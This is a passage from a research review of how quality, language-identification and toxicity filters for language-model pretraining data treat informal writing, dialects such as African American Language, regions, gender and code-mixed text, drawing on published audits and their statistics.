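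Nait Saada and colleagues found support for this objection. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several sets of positive examples and stricter or looser cutoffs. Stricter filtering usually raised scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC benchmark. But for most sets, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text weren't the best at predicting the positive examples themselves, and some did worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Filtering had brought the selected pages closer to the benchmarks than to the examples that were supposed to define quality. Using the ARC-Easy questions as positive examples gave the highest ARC-Easy scores.

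Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether training on better text helps a model predict worse text. It mostly did when they created the worse text by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they used a quality classifier's scores to separate better text from worse. A model therefore may not learn from high-scoring pages everything it could learn from low-scoring ones.

The FineWeb-Edu results are consistent with this. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exams than the model trained on FineWeb, but it was worse at predicting everyday writing. Its perplexity on Reddit posts was 29.9, compared with 23.8 for the FineWeb model, and its perplexity on tweets was about twice the FineWeb model's. Penedo and colleagues chose their cutoff of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the right ending for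 a passage.

Defenders of the filters can argue that the gains extend beyond a few exams. Li and colleagues found that their classifier also beat the GPT-3-style mixture on the average of 53 tasks, including tests of common sense, although its lead was 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 on the core tasks. When they removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag questions from the training data, scores on both tests rose slightly. This makes it unlikely that leaked test questions explain the gains, but it doesn't show whether a shared style does.

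The researchers also trained their model further to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests, it won 16.6% of comparisons, while Google's Gemma won 10.4% and Llama 3 won 22.9%. The gains can carry over, then, to a kind of task that people give chatbots. But OpenHermes contains this kind of writing, so the test isn't fully independent of the filter.

Another reply is that classifiers help mainly by removing rubbish. Nait Saada and colleagues take this view, though they reject the idea that the scores measure quality in general. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the lowest-ranked documents in a manual check were poorly written or uninformative. This is a good argument for deleting the worst pages but a weaker one for keeping only the top tenth, because a filter that strict also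 removes a lot of text that nobody would call rubbish.

The benchmark gains have value despite this objection, since people want models that know science and explain things well. But a benchmark that never tests slang or casual conversation can't show that a model loses nothing when developers remove such text from its training data.

### Training on one register at a time

Informal text does better than its reputation suggests, even on these benchmarks. In the register experiments mentioned earlier, Myntti and colleagues trained separate models on nine registers, two narrower ones (news and descriptions), pages that were both instructions and information, and the natural mix of all registers. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of English, with some text repeated where a register had too little. To avoid favouring any register, the team used web text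 from HPLT that had been deduplicated but had not gone through the final cleaning.

They tested the models on nine benchmarks: MMLU, two versions of ARC, HellaSwag and five others that cover common sense, social situations, physical reasoning, pronouns and elementary science.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| All registers, natural mix | 45.7% |
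| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and opinion blogs | 44.7% |
| Instructions, including recipes | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Information, including wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
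| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on opinion text scored 2.9 points higher than the one trained on news, and the model trained on discussion forums scored 1.3 points higher, although news is more carefully edited. Small gaps may not be reliable, because only one model was trained on each kind of text. The opinion model did especially well on questions about common sense, social situations and pronouns, while the news model was relatively strong on MMLU.

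Forums did less well in mixtures. A blend of instructions, descriptions and pages that were both instructions and information scored 46.6%. Adding opinion text raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative text lowered it to 47.2%, and then adding discussion forums lowered it to 46.4%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each addition replaced some of the existing text. The last drop could mean that forum text is harmful, or only that it is less useful for these tests than the text it replaced.

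These registers are also only a rough guide to formality. Opinion text includes sermons as well as reviews, and a forum for lawyers may be formal. Myntti and colleagues tested only English and warn that their results may not apply to other languages.

Neither opinion nor discussion is rare on the English web. Burchell and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label the registers of the English pages in HPLT:

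| Register | Share of English pages |
|---|---|
| Information | 27.1% |
| More than one register | 23.6% |
| Narrative | 18.1% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 10.8% |
| Discussion | 6.5% |
| Opinion | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | 3.3% |
| Instructions | 1.8% |
| Lyrics and poems | 0.5% |
| Interviews and speeches | 0.2% |
| No label | 2.5% |

The true share of discussion is probably higher than 6.5%, because a forum thread that also counts as opinion falls under "more than one register", and Burchell and colleagues set their extraction tool to leave out reader comments.

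## What audits of English filters found

The register experiments compared how useful different kinds of text are for training, but didn't measure how much of each kind filters remove. Three audits of English text come closer to measuring that. One groups texts by the area where the writers went to school, another by who runs the website, and the third by dialect.

### Scores for school newspapers

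High school newspapers are well suited to an audit because their writers are of similar age and work in the same genre, and each school's address links its newspaper to public data on wealth and education. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American schools with a replica of GPT-3's quality filter, which they built from OpenAI's description.

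A question-and-answer profile of a graduating student, who told younger students to "turn in your dang work", scored 0.001, while a news report about a Nike advertising campaign scored 0.99. Because these articles differ in topic as well as style, the researchers ran a regression on 10,000 opinion articles to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

| Feature of the article | Effect on score (points out of 100) |
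|---|---|
| About Trump and the election, compared with food | +35 |
| About sport, compared with food | +25 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains "I", "we", "you" or similar | −5 |

The five-point drop is this audit's closest measure of a penalty for informality, because informal writers often use "I" and "you". The drop is much smaller than the effect of topic.

The researchers then averaged the scores for each school's newspaper and compared 968 schools. The average was about one point higher where the urban share of the county's population was 14 percentage points higher, or where the share of local adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. It was higher by a similar amount where local home values were twice as high or the school had four times as many students.

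These small effects add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000, and another is in an entirely urban county, where the figures are 55% and $600,000. The regression predicts that the urban school's newspaper will score about 0.11 higher. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, a rise from 0.20 to 0.31 would increase an article's chance of being kept from 0.5% to 0.9%. This is only a rough guide, because the rule applies to single articles, not averages.

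The effect of wealth is the least certain. Home values lost statistical significance when the researchers added either the schools' racial make-up or the county's Republican vote share to the regression. Urban location also lost significance when they added vote share. Education remained significant in both versions. Together, the features explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The comparison between schools also doesn't establish why rural students scored lower. It didn't control for topic or length, so they may have written shorter articles or covered more school events. Nobody measured dialect. The sample includes only schools that used a particular website template, which probably leaves out the poorest schools and perhaps the richest.

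### Accuracy, exam grades and literary prizes

The differences between schools might matter less if the filter scored text higher for being better in some other way, so Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with three human standards.

Quality scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. An article falsely claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

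The filter also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. Answers to the travel question tended to describe personal experiences.

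Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

A low score from this filter is therefore weak evidence that a text is inaccurate or badly written. None of these comparisons includes junk, so they don't count against using the filter to remove spam. But even if OpenAI only wanted to remove junk, that doesn't explain why a poem should be less likely to pass the filter than fan fiction.

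### Who runs a website

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much wider range of text than school newspapers. They found 10.3 million websites with a page on which a person or organisation describes themselves, and used that page to work out the site's topic, its country, and whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation. For individuals, they also extracted occupations and other roles, such as "mother". They then ran the filters on another page chosen at random from each site.

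Four of the filters were classifiers trained on different positive examples, a fifth measured perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, and the rest were a set of surface rules and four language identifiers. Lucy and colleagues applied the surface rules with their original cutoffs. For the other filters, they mostly looked at which pages scored in the top and bottom tenths.

They expected organisations to do better, because many can afford professional editors. Instead, individuals did better:

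| Filter | Individuals' pages in the top tenth | Organisations' pages in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to Wikipedia, books and linked pages (as for GPT-3) | 15% | 8% |
| Likeness to pages linked from Reddit | 14% | 9% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 12% | 9% |
| Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia | 12% | 9% |
| Likeness to pages that Wikipedia cites | 11% | 10% |
| English score from fastText | 17% | 8% |

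The surface rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages.

Filters may still work against everyday writing even though they scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, because this comparison doesn't separate informal text from formal text. A surgeon's formal biography counts as an individual's page, and organisations run most of the sites that sell products, whose pages are often short and repetitive. Individuals still scored higher when Lucy and colleagues compared pages within the same topic, except under the classifier that looks for pages like those Wikipedia cites. The result suggests that filters score continuous prose higher than catalogues, whoever wrote it.

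Average scores can mislead, and blogs are an example. In one group of sites, the most typical words were "blog", "like" and "love". The GPT-3-style classifier placed 16% of their pages in the top tenth and another 16% in the bottom tenth. A filter that kept only the top tenth would increase the share of blogs in a corpus, while one that removed only the bottom tenth would reduce it.

Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher under all five reference-based quality filters, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23). Prestige therefore accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in average score between occupations. Higher-paid occupations scored significantly higher under only two filters, the surface rules and Wikipedia perplexity.

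Topic probably explains the more extreme cases. The GPT-3-style classifier put 38% of news correspondents' pages in its top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. It also gave high scores to news sites in general and low scores to sites about property.

### English pages from Asia

Language identifiers treated regions more unequally than most of the quality classifiers did. CLD2, an older identifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

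The effect on a corpus is smaller than that ratio suggests. If CLD2 removed 4% of the Northern European pages, for example, it would remove 9.6% of the Eastern Asian ones. It would keep 96% and 90.4%, so the number of Eastern Asian pages per Northern European page would fall by about 6%. Lucy and colleagues had to use a cutoff of 0.99 for CLD2 because most pages had tied scores. The Pile used 0.50, and the gap might be different at that cutoff.

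After Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, length, type of owner and whether the country was mainly English-speaking, pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores of any continent under all four language identifiers. One reason is that many contained paragraphs in another language. Regions whose pages had more of these paragraphs had lower English scores, with an average correlation of −0.79 across the four identifiers.

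The researchers read some of the "non-English" paragraphs and found two problems. The identifiers had misclassified some English paragraphs because they were full of names of products, people or places. Other paragraphs were in another language because the writer had switched languages or added a translation. A Taipei bakery that describes each cake in English and Chinese could lose both versions this way.

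The audit may understate the problem because it included only pages with a fastText English score above 0.5, which left out the pages with the least recognisable English. The fastText results are more relevant to current pipelines than the CLD2 figure because the audit's bottom-tenth cutoff for fastText was 0.68, close to FineWeb's cutoff of 0.65.

The four quality classifiers showed little bias against Asia. With topic and the other features held constant, pages from Asia scored almost the same as pages from Africa, the baseline continent. The classifiers scored pages from Britain, the United States and the other core English-speaking countries slightly lower than comparable pages from elsewhere in the same regions. Wikipedia perplexity, however, did put pages from Asia at a disadvantage.

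Scores did not track countries' gross domestic product either. Three filters showed a weak correlation, but it disappeared when Lucy and colleagues left out China, which has a very large economy and low scores. In many countries, English pages may be a poor sample of what people write. Travel was the most common topic on Northern African sites, for example, and those pages may well be written for tourists.

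The filters in this audit are mostly older types, and the researchers tested each one separately, not in a full pipeline. *QuRating* (2024) repeated the test with a newer filter. Like FineWeb-Edu's, it predicts a language model's ratings, but for writing style, facts, educational value and required expertise. For each criterion, the team sampled 10% of the pages, giving those with higher ratings a better chance of selection. The selection was slightly more balanced than with the older filters, but some gaps were still large. Sampling by required expertise kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy".

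Selecting pages by writing-style rating also favoured some regions, keeping 12% of pages from Southern and Western Europe but 8% of those from Eastern and Southern Asia. When the team took the highest-rated 10% of pages instead of sampling, the gaps between topics, roles and regions became much larger. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM use fixed cutoffs of this kind, so the sampling results may understate the gaps that current filters produce.

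### African American Language

Neither of these audits identified dialects. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for African American Language (AAL) in 12 mostly English corpora, using a detector trained on tweets that estimates how closely a text matches the language of African American users. It compared AAL with what the paper calls White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia.

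| Corpus | Share of documents that the detector labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text, had the highest share, and FineWeb-Edu had the lowest. C4's rank is partly due to its word list, since its share was 0.11% without the list.

The most informative comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that an educational filter kept. The AAL share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. If the detector were reliable, the filter would have been about 30 times less likely to keep an AAL page than an average page. But many of the pages the detector labeled as AAL were about music, and an educational filter would probably reject most of those in any dialect.

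Filters can't be the only reason for the low shares. AAL made up only 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, where few filters had run, although the margin of error was large (±0.09 percentage points). Other imbalances also begin in the source text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared American and British forms of the same words in six corpora. American spellings dominated in all of them. They made up 73% even in Wikipedia, where a filter that favors Wikipedia-like text can't be the cause.

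Deas and colleagues therefore also tested filters directly. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be WME. They ran 16 filters on both groups, and 13 gave the AAL group a lower average score. These included filters for language and toxicity as well as quality.

Length may explain part of the difference. The AAL documents were about 35% shorter on average, and both earlier audits found that quality classifiers tend to score longer texts higher. Average scores also don't determine what share of documents a filter keeps, as the blogs in the website audit show.

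In a second test, the researchers ran the filters on AAL conversation transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. This suggests that the filters are more likely to reject lyrics than everyday speech, but the test doesn't show whether they penalised the dialect, because it had no matching WME texts. Conversation transcripts are rare online, however, which is one reason Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

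### What the detector actually found

The main weakness of this audit is the detector. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL, all with some training in linguistics, to check 1,054 texts that it had found in C4. Fewer than half contained recognisable features of AAL, and the share was lowest where the detector was most confident:

| Detector's probability of AAL | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
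|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 23.0% |

Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The detector learned which words were typical of African American users on Twitter, and a page of rappers' names can contain many of those words without any sentences in AAL. A real conversation in AAL also includes many words that everyone uses, which probably lowers the detector's confidence that it is AAL.

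The test of 16 filters used only texts with at least an 80% probability of being African American Language (AAL). In C4, only about 30% of texts above that threshold had AAL features. The annotators didn't check texts from RedPajama-v2, so the share there may be different.

This could distort the result. Suppose a filter gives real AAL and WME the same average score of 0, but gives lists of names and search terms an average of −1. If 30% of the AAL group is real AAL and the rest is such lists, the group averages −0.7. The filter would seem strongly biased against AAL even though it treated the two dialects equally.

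The errors could also hide a bias against the dialect. Two of the three filters that preferred the AAL group used Wikipedia for their positive examples, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-trained classifier favoured sites about music. The two filters may have scored the AAL group highly because of the musicians' names, even if they penalise the dialect itself.

The annotators thought that even among C4 texts with real AAL features, 51% were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies that imitated AAL in their marketing. A filter that kept more of the text detected as AAL would therefore not necessarily give a model more writing by African Americans.

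Detectors that look for grammar instead of typical words have a similar problem. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes tools that search chatbot requests for grammatical features of AAL and of Singlish, a variety of English from Singapore. The tools flagged far more dialect than the requests contained, so the team didn't use any of the requests the tools had selected.

### How the findings fit together

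The audits give good reason to doubt that quality filters are neutral between kinds of English. The preferences for certain topics and for longer texts are the best supported, because two audits found them in very different collections. The evidence about informality is weaker. First- and second-person pronouns lowered scores in school newspapers, and 13 filters gave lower scores to a group of texts that contained some AAL. No audit measured the retention rate of text that people had confirmed to be informal or dialectal, which is the evidence needed to support the first premise.

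Some of the findings appear to conflict because the audits compared different things. Local wealth predicted higher scores in the school audit, at least in the main analysis, while national income did not predict scores in the website audit. The school audit compared students writing for similar newspapers within one country. The website audit compared whole countries, and a hotel in Tunisia may pay for the same polished English as a hotel in France.

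The results for individuals and for AAL are also compatible, because a filter can score a personal website in standard English above both a product list and a personal website in AAL. Testing this would require pages by individuals on the same topics and of similar length, with dialect labels from speakers of the dialect.

Some findings could hold in other languages because they follow from how the filters work. A classifier trained on chosen examples will tend to favour their topics, whatever the language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* supports this with the finding that the classifier selected different areas of knowledge when the team drew a different sample of positive examples. The penalty for mixed-language pages could also carry over, since a language identifier that gives each page one label can give a Tamil page with English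 paragraphs as low a confidence score as an English page with Chinese ones.

The findings about social groups are less likely to transfer to other languages. They reflect the history and place of AAL in American society, and the link there between home values and schools. In Zurich, bankers and cleaners both speak Swiss German, so a filter that removed it wouldn't single out a poorer group, though it could still remove a lot of everyday writing.

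Filters that rely on a language model's ratings may add their own bias outside English. *QuRating* found that its ratings favoured English Wikipedia articles over those in other languages, although the language model had instructions to ignore language. Wikipedia is formal in every language, so informality can't explain the gap. But the articles may also differ in length and detail, and the rating model's Wikipedia training examples were all in English.

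## Toxicity filters, dialect and mentions of minorities

A page that passes a quality classifier can still fail a toxicity filter, which is meant to remove hateful, obscene or abusive text. Developers filter with word lists, trained classifiers or both. Either method can miss real abuse and can also remove harmless informal writing, which probably contains more swearing, teasing and quoted insults than an encyclopedia does.

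### How word lists and classifiers work

A word list works in three steps:

1. Developers choose a list of words and phrases.
2. A program compares every word on a page with the list.
3. If it finds a match, it deletes the page, or in some pipelines only the sentence.

The C4 team used a list known as the Shutterstock list, after the stock photo company. It was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, according to Dodge, Sap and colleagues in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). A false positive does very little harm in that setting, because people can still type the word themselves, but in a training corpus it removes a whole page.

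Long pages are at greater risk because one match is enough. If each word has a probability *q* of being a harmless match, then for a page of *n* words:

probability of at least one match = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1 in 20,000, a 200-word comment has a 1% chance of deletion, and a 10,000-word court ruling has a 39% chance.

A trained classifier takes more preparation:

1. People label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless.
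2. A program learns which words and runs of characters are more common in the toxic ones.
3. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1.
4. Developers choose a cutoff and remove whatever scores above it.

One widely used classifier of this kind comes with Dolma, an English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. It is a fastText model trained on comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, collected and labelled.

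Reclaimed slurs cause trouble for both word lists and classifiers. A word list contains no information about who is speaking or to whom. A classifier can take context into account, but if a slur appeared mostly as an insult in its training comments, the word alone may push the score over the cutoff. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that praises a character as "a blonde baby dyke". Automated systems flagged the sentence, but human annotators would have kept it.

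Dialect causes similar errors. The C4 list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves, where it is much less offensive than it would be from a white speaker. A classifier learns from people's labels, so if the annotators don't know a dialect and mistake friendly teasing for hostility, the classifier will repeat their error.

Quoted abuse is hard to filter because the offensive word is the same whether someone uses it or objects to it. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned*, illustrate this with two sentences in Hinglish. *Ladki ko [SLUR] bol diya* means "She was called [SLUR]", and *Ladki ko [SLUR] bolna galat hai* means "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong". They label the first misogynistic and the second harmless. A word-list filter would remove both or neither. The first label is debatable, because the sentence could be a witness's report.

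### The C4 word list

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version to which its builders had not applied their word list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This fits the prediction that long pages are more likely to contain a match by chance, although long erotic stories could also explain part of the difference.

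The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian", were the most likely to lead to removal. When they read a small sample of the documents the list removed, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

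The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model labelled as AAL and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. It therefore kept 58% of AAL documents and 93.8% of white-aligned ones, which reduced the ratio of AAL to white-aligned documents by 38%.

Those figures depend on a model trained on tweets and US census data, which probably mislabels many pages as AAL, like the detector in the later audit by Deas and colleagues. The figures may also be partly circular, because a reclaimed slur that is common in AAL tweets could both lead the model to label a page as AAL and get the page removed. The 42% is good evidence that the list removed pages with vocabulary typical of African American users, but it is not a reliable removal rate for the dialect itself.

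Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word blocklists to filter web text. Classifiers have become common since C4 was built, but the Shutterstock list still appears in newer audits.

### Mentions of women and men

*What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers keep harmful text out of pretraining. It identified eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked web addresses and the use of trusted sources only. Reports on ten models, among them GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such filtering. Developers had generally become less open about their methods, and some described them only in broad terms. Google's report on its Gemma models covered the subject in one short paragraph. Unusually, the Dolma team tested its toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

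Because most developers don't publish their filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt or reused seven. They ran the filters on five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked at sentences or documents that named a person with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and took the person's gender and origin from that entry. Their "post-colonial" category includes people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

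| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality: likeness to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
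| Quality: likeness to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. Perspective is a Google toxicity classifier, and profanity-check is the tool The Pile's team used. The toxicity filters mostly removed mentions of women at higher rates, though the difference was tiny for Perspective.

Sexual vocabulary explains much of the pattern for women. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most frequent before filtering. "Model" was similarly overrepresented among post-colonial women. Developers may have wanted many of these removals, but others are plainly mistakes. One of the top five matches for the Hatebase list, which is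 supposed to catch hate speech, was "married to", a phrase common in ordinary biographies. Some of the matches for "dick" may have been the name Dick.

The two quality filters removed mentions of men at higher rates, and Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test why. They could rule out that the filters were removing toxic text about men, because sentences flagged by the toxicity filters were more likely than average to be kept. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of flagged ones. For the Reddit-based filter, the figures were 55% and 69%. Men may appear more often on types of page that quality filters score low, such as lists and catalogues, but that is a guess.

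Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm-reduction filters make women less visible in training data. Their numbers support this for toxicity filters alone, but the effect is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The removal rates in the table imply that this share falls to 21.2% after the Shutterstock list and rises to 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality filter. In a pipeline with both filters, the quality filter would probably affect women's share more.

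A result for one toxicity filter may not hold for another, even in English. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier had flagged.

These results are about famous people mentioned on a page. They don't show how filters treat writing by women, or pages about women who have no Wikidata entry.

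### Four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to words for groups, such as "transgender" or "Guatemalan". They tested the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a neural classifier retrained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. They also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content. Guardrails don't affect pretraining, but if they flag the same subjects as the filters, a chatbot may be unable to discuss subjects that were already rare in its training data.

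| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Central American mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

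Of the four filters, only the Shutterstock list flagged mentions of transgender people and Central Americans at higher rates. All three guardrails did too, and their decisions across the whole collection overlapped more with the Shutterstock list than with the other filters. Sexual content could account for part of that overlap. The results don't show that pretraining filters in general are biased against these groups.

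Stranisci and colleagues describe the percentages as rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The 99.3% is therefore the share of those flagged sentences about Central Americans that the Shutterstock list would remove, not the share of all sentences about them.

Such rates can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about Hondurans and 10,000 about Norwegians. The four filters together flag 100 sentences about Hondurans, 99 of which the Shutterstock list flags, and 1,000 about Norwegians, 500 of which the list flags. Among flagged sentences, the list's flag rate is 99% for Hondurans and 50% for Norwegians, but it flags only about 1% of all the sentences about Hondurans and 5% of those about Norwegians.

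The published numbers don't entirely fit the description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so some unflagged sentences may have been included. The confidence intervals also assume that sentences are independent, so a few repetitive websites, such as escort directories, could produce a rate as extreme as the one for Central America.

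Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors scrape and examine a wart.

The 88.5% probably exaggerates how often filters are wrong. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than a random sample of flagged text. They also asked the students to consider the harm of removing a sentence, which may have made the students more lenient. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because they kept most sentences. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where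 1 is perfect. Two students are also too few to represent the people the sentences mention.

The students also found errors in the other direction, since an obscenity list can't catch a degrading sentence that contains no obscene words. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and all four filters had passed at least one of these, an advertisement for webcam performers.

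All of these sentences were in English. The audit also selected them by what they mention, so it provides no evidence about dialect or informality.

### Code-mixed text

When a toxicity filter is applied to text that mixes languages, its false positives remove harmless writing and its false negatives leave abuse in the corpus. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on two collections of Hinglish posts. It compared Detoxify, an open-source English classifier, with a classifier for Indian languages and a set of hand-written rules for threats and severe slurs.

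| Posts | Detoxify | Indian-language classifier | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse with English profanity (flagged) | 98.5% | 48.8% | 5.6% |
| Abuse with romanised slurs (flagged) | 6.7% | 12.6% | 54.4% |
| Violent threats (flagged) | 83.3% | 59.0% | 100% |
| Harmless slang or quoted abuse (wrongly flagged) | 62.8% | 44.7% | 5.5% |

Detoxify recognised almost all the abuse that contained English swear words. It missed 93% of the abuse with romanised Hindi slurs, and it flagged 63% of the harmless posts that contained slang or quoted an insult. If a forum had 100 abusive posts with Hindi slurs and 100 of these harmless posts, Detoxify would remove about 7 of the abusive posts and 63 of the harmless ones.

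Raising the cutoff would spare more slang but miss even more of the romanised abuse, and lowering it would do the opposite. Only a classifier that better separates the two kinds of text can reduce both errors at once.

The 63% comes from 199 posts that Chebolu and colleagues call "false alarms", so it isn't a general error rate for informal Hinglish. These posts may be unusually misleading. The rules' perfect score on threats is also somewhat suspect, because similar keywords may have helped define that group of posts. Detoxify is mainly a moderation tool, but Dolma's classifier was also trained on English comments collected by Jigsaw and could easily make the same errors.

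A classifier can learn to separate abuse from objections to abuse, at least in simple sentences. Yadav and Bhardwaj generated 72 pairs like the one about calling a woman a slur, each with one abusive sentence and one that condemned or mentioned the slur. They hid the slurs so that only the surrounding words differed. A rule that flags every sentence with a slur is right half the time on these pairs. The best of five simple classifiers passed all 72 sentences that condemned or mentioned the slur, but also let through 14 of the 72 abusive ones. A large language model labelled every sentence correctly. But the sentences came from a small set of templates, and real posts are much messier.

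Yadav and Bhardwaj also show how published accuracy scores can mislead. In an existing set of 500 Hinglish comments, the people who prepared the data had replaced offensive words with markers. A rule that looked only for these markers classified every comment correctly, because the markers appeared in all of the misogynistic comments and none of the harmless ones.

### Other languages and translation

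Many languages have no good toxicity classifier. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025) notes that Perspective covers 17 languages, of which only Hindi and Hinglish are Indian. The service may also treat the languages it covers unequally. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) cites research in which Perspective misread German text as more toxic. Developers who rely on Perspective will need a replacement, because Google plans to close it after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

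With a single cutoff for all languages, a bias like the one for German would make the filter remove more German text. The Apertus team avoids this by removing the highest-scoring 5% in each language. But this doesn't help if the classifier confuses slang with abuse, because slang would then make up too much of the removed text.

Another option is to translate a text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, compares this method with direct classification in 17 languages. It uses AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

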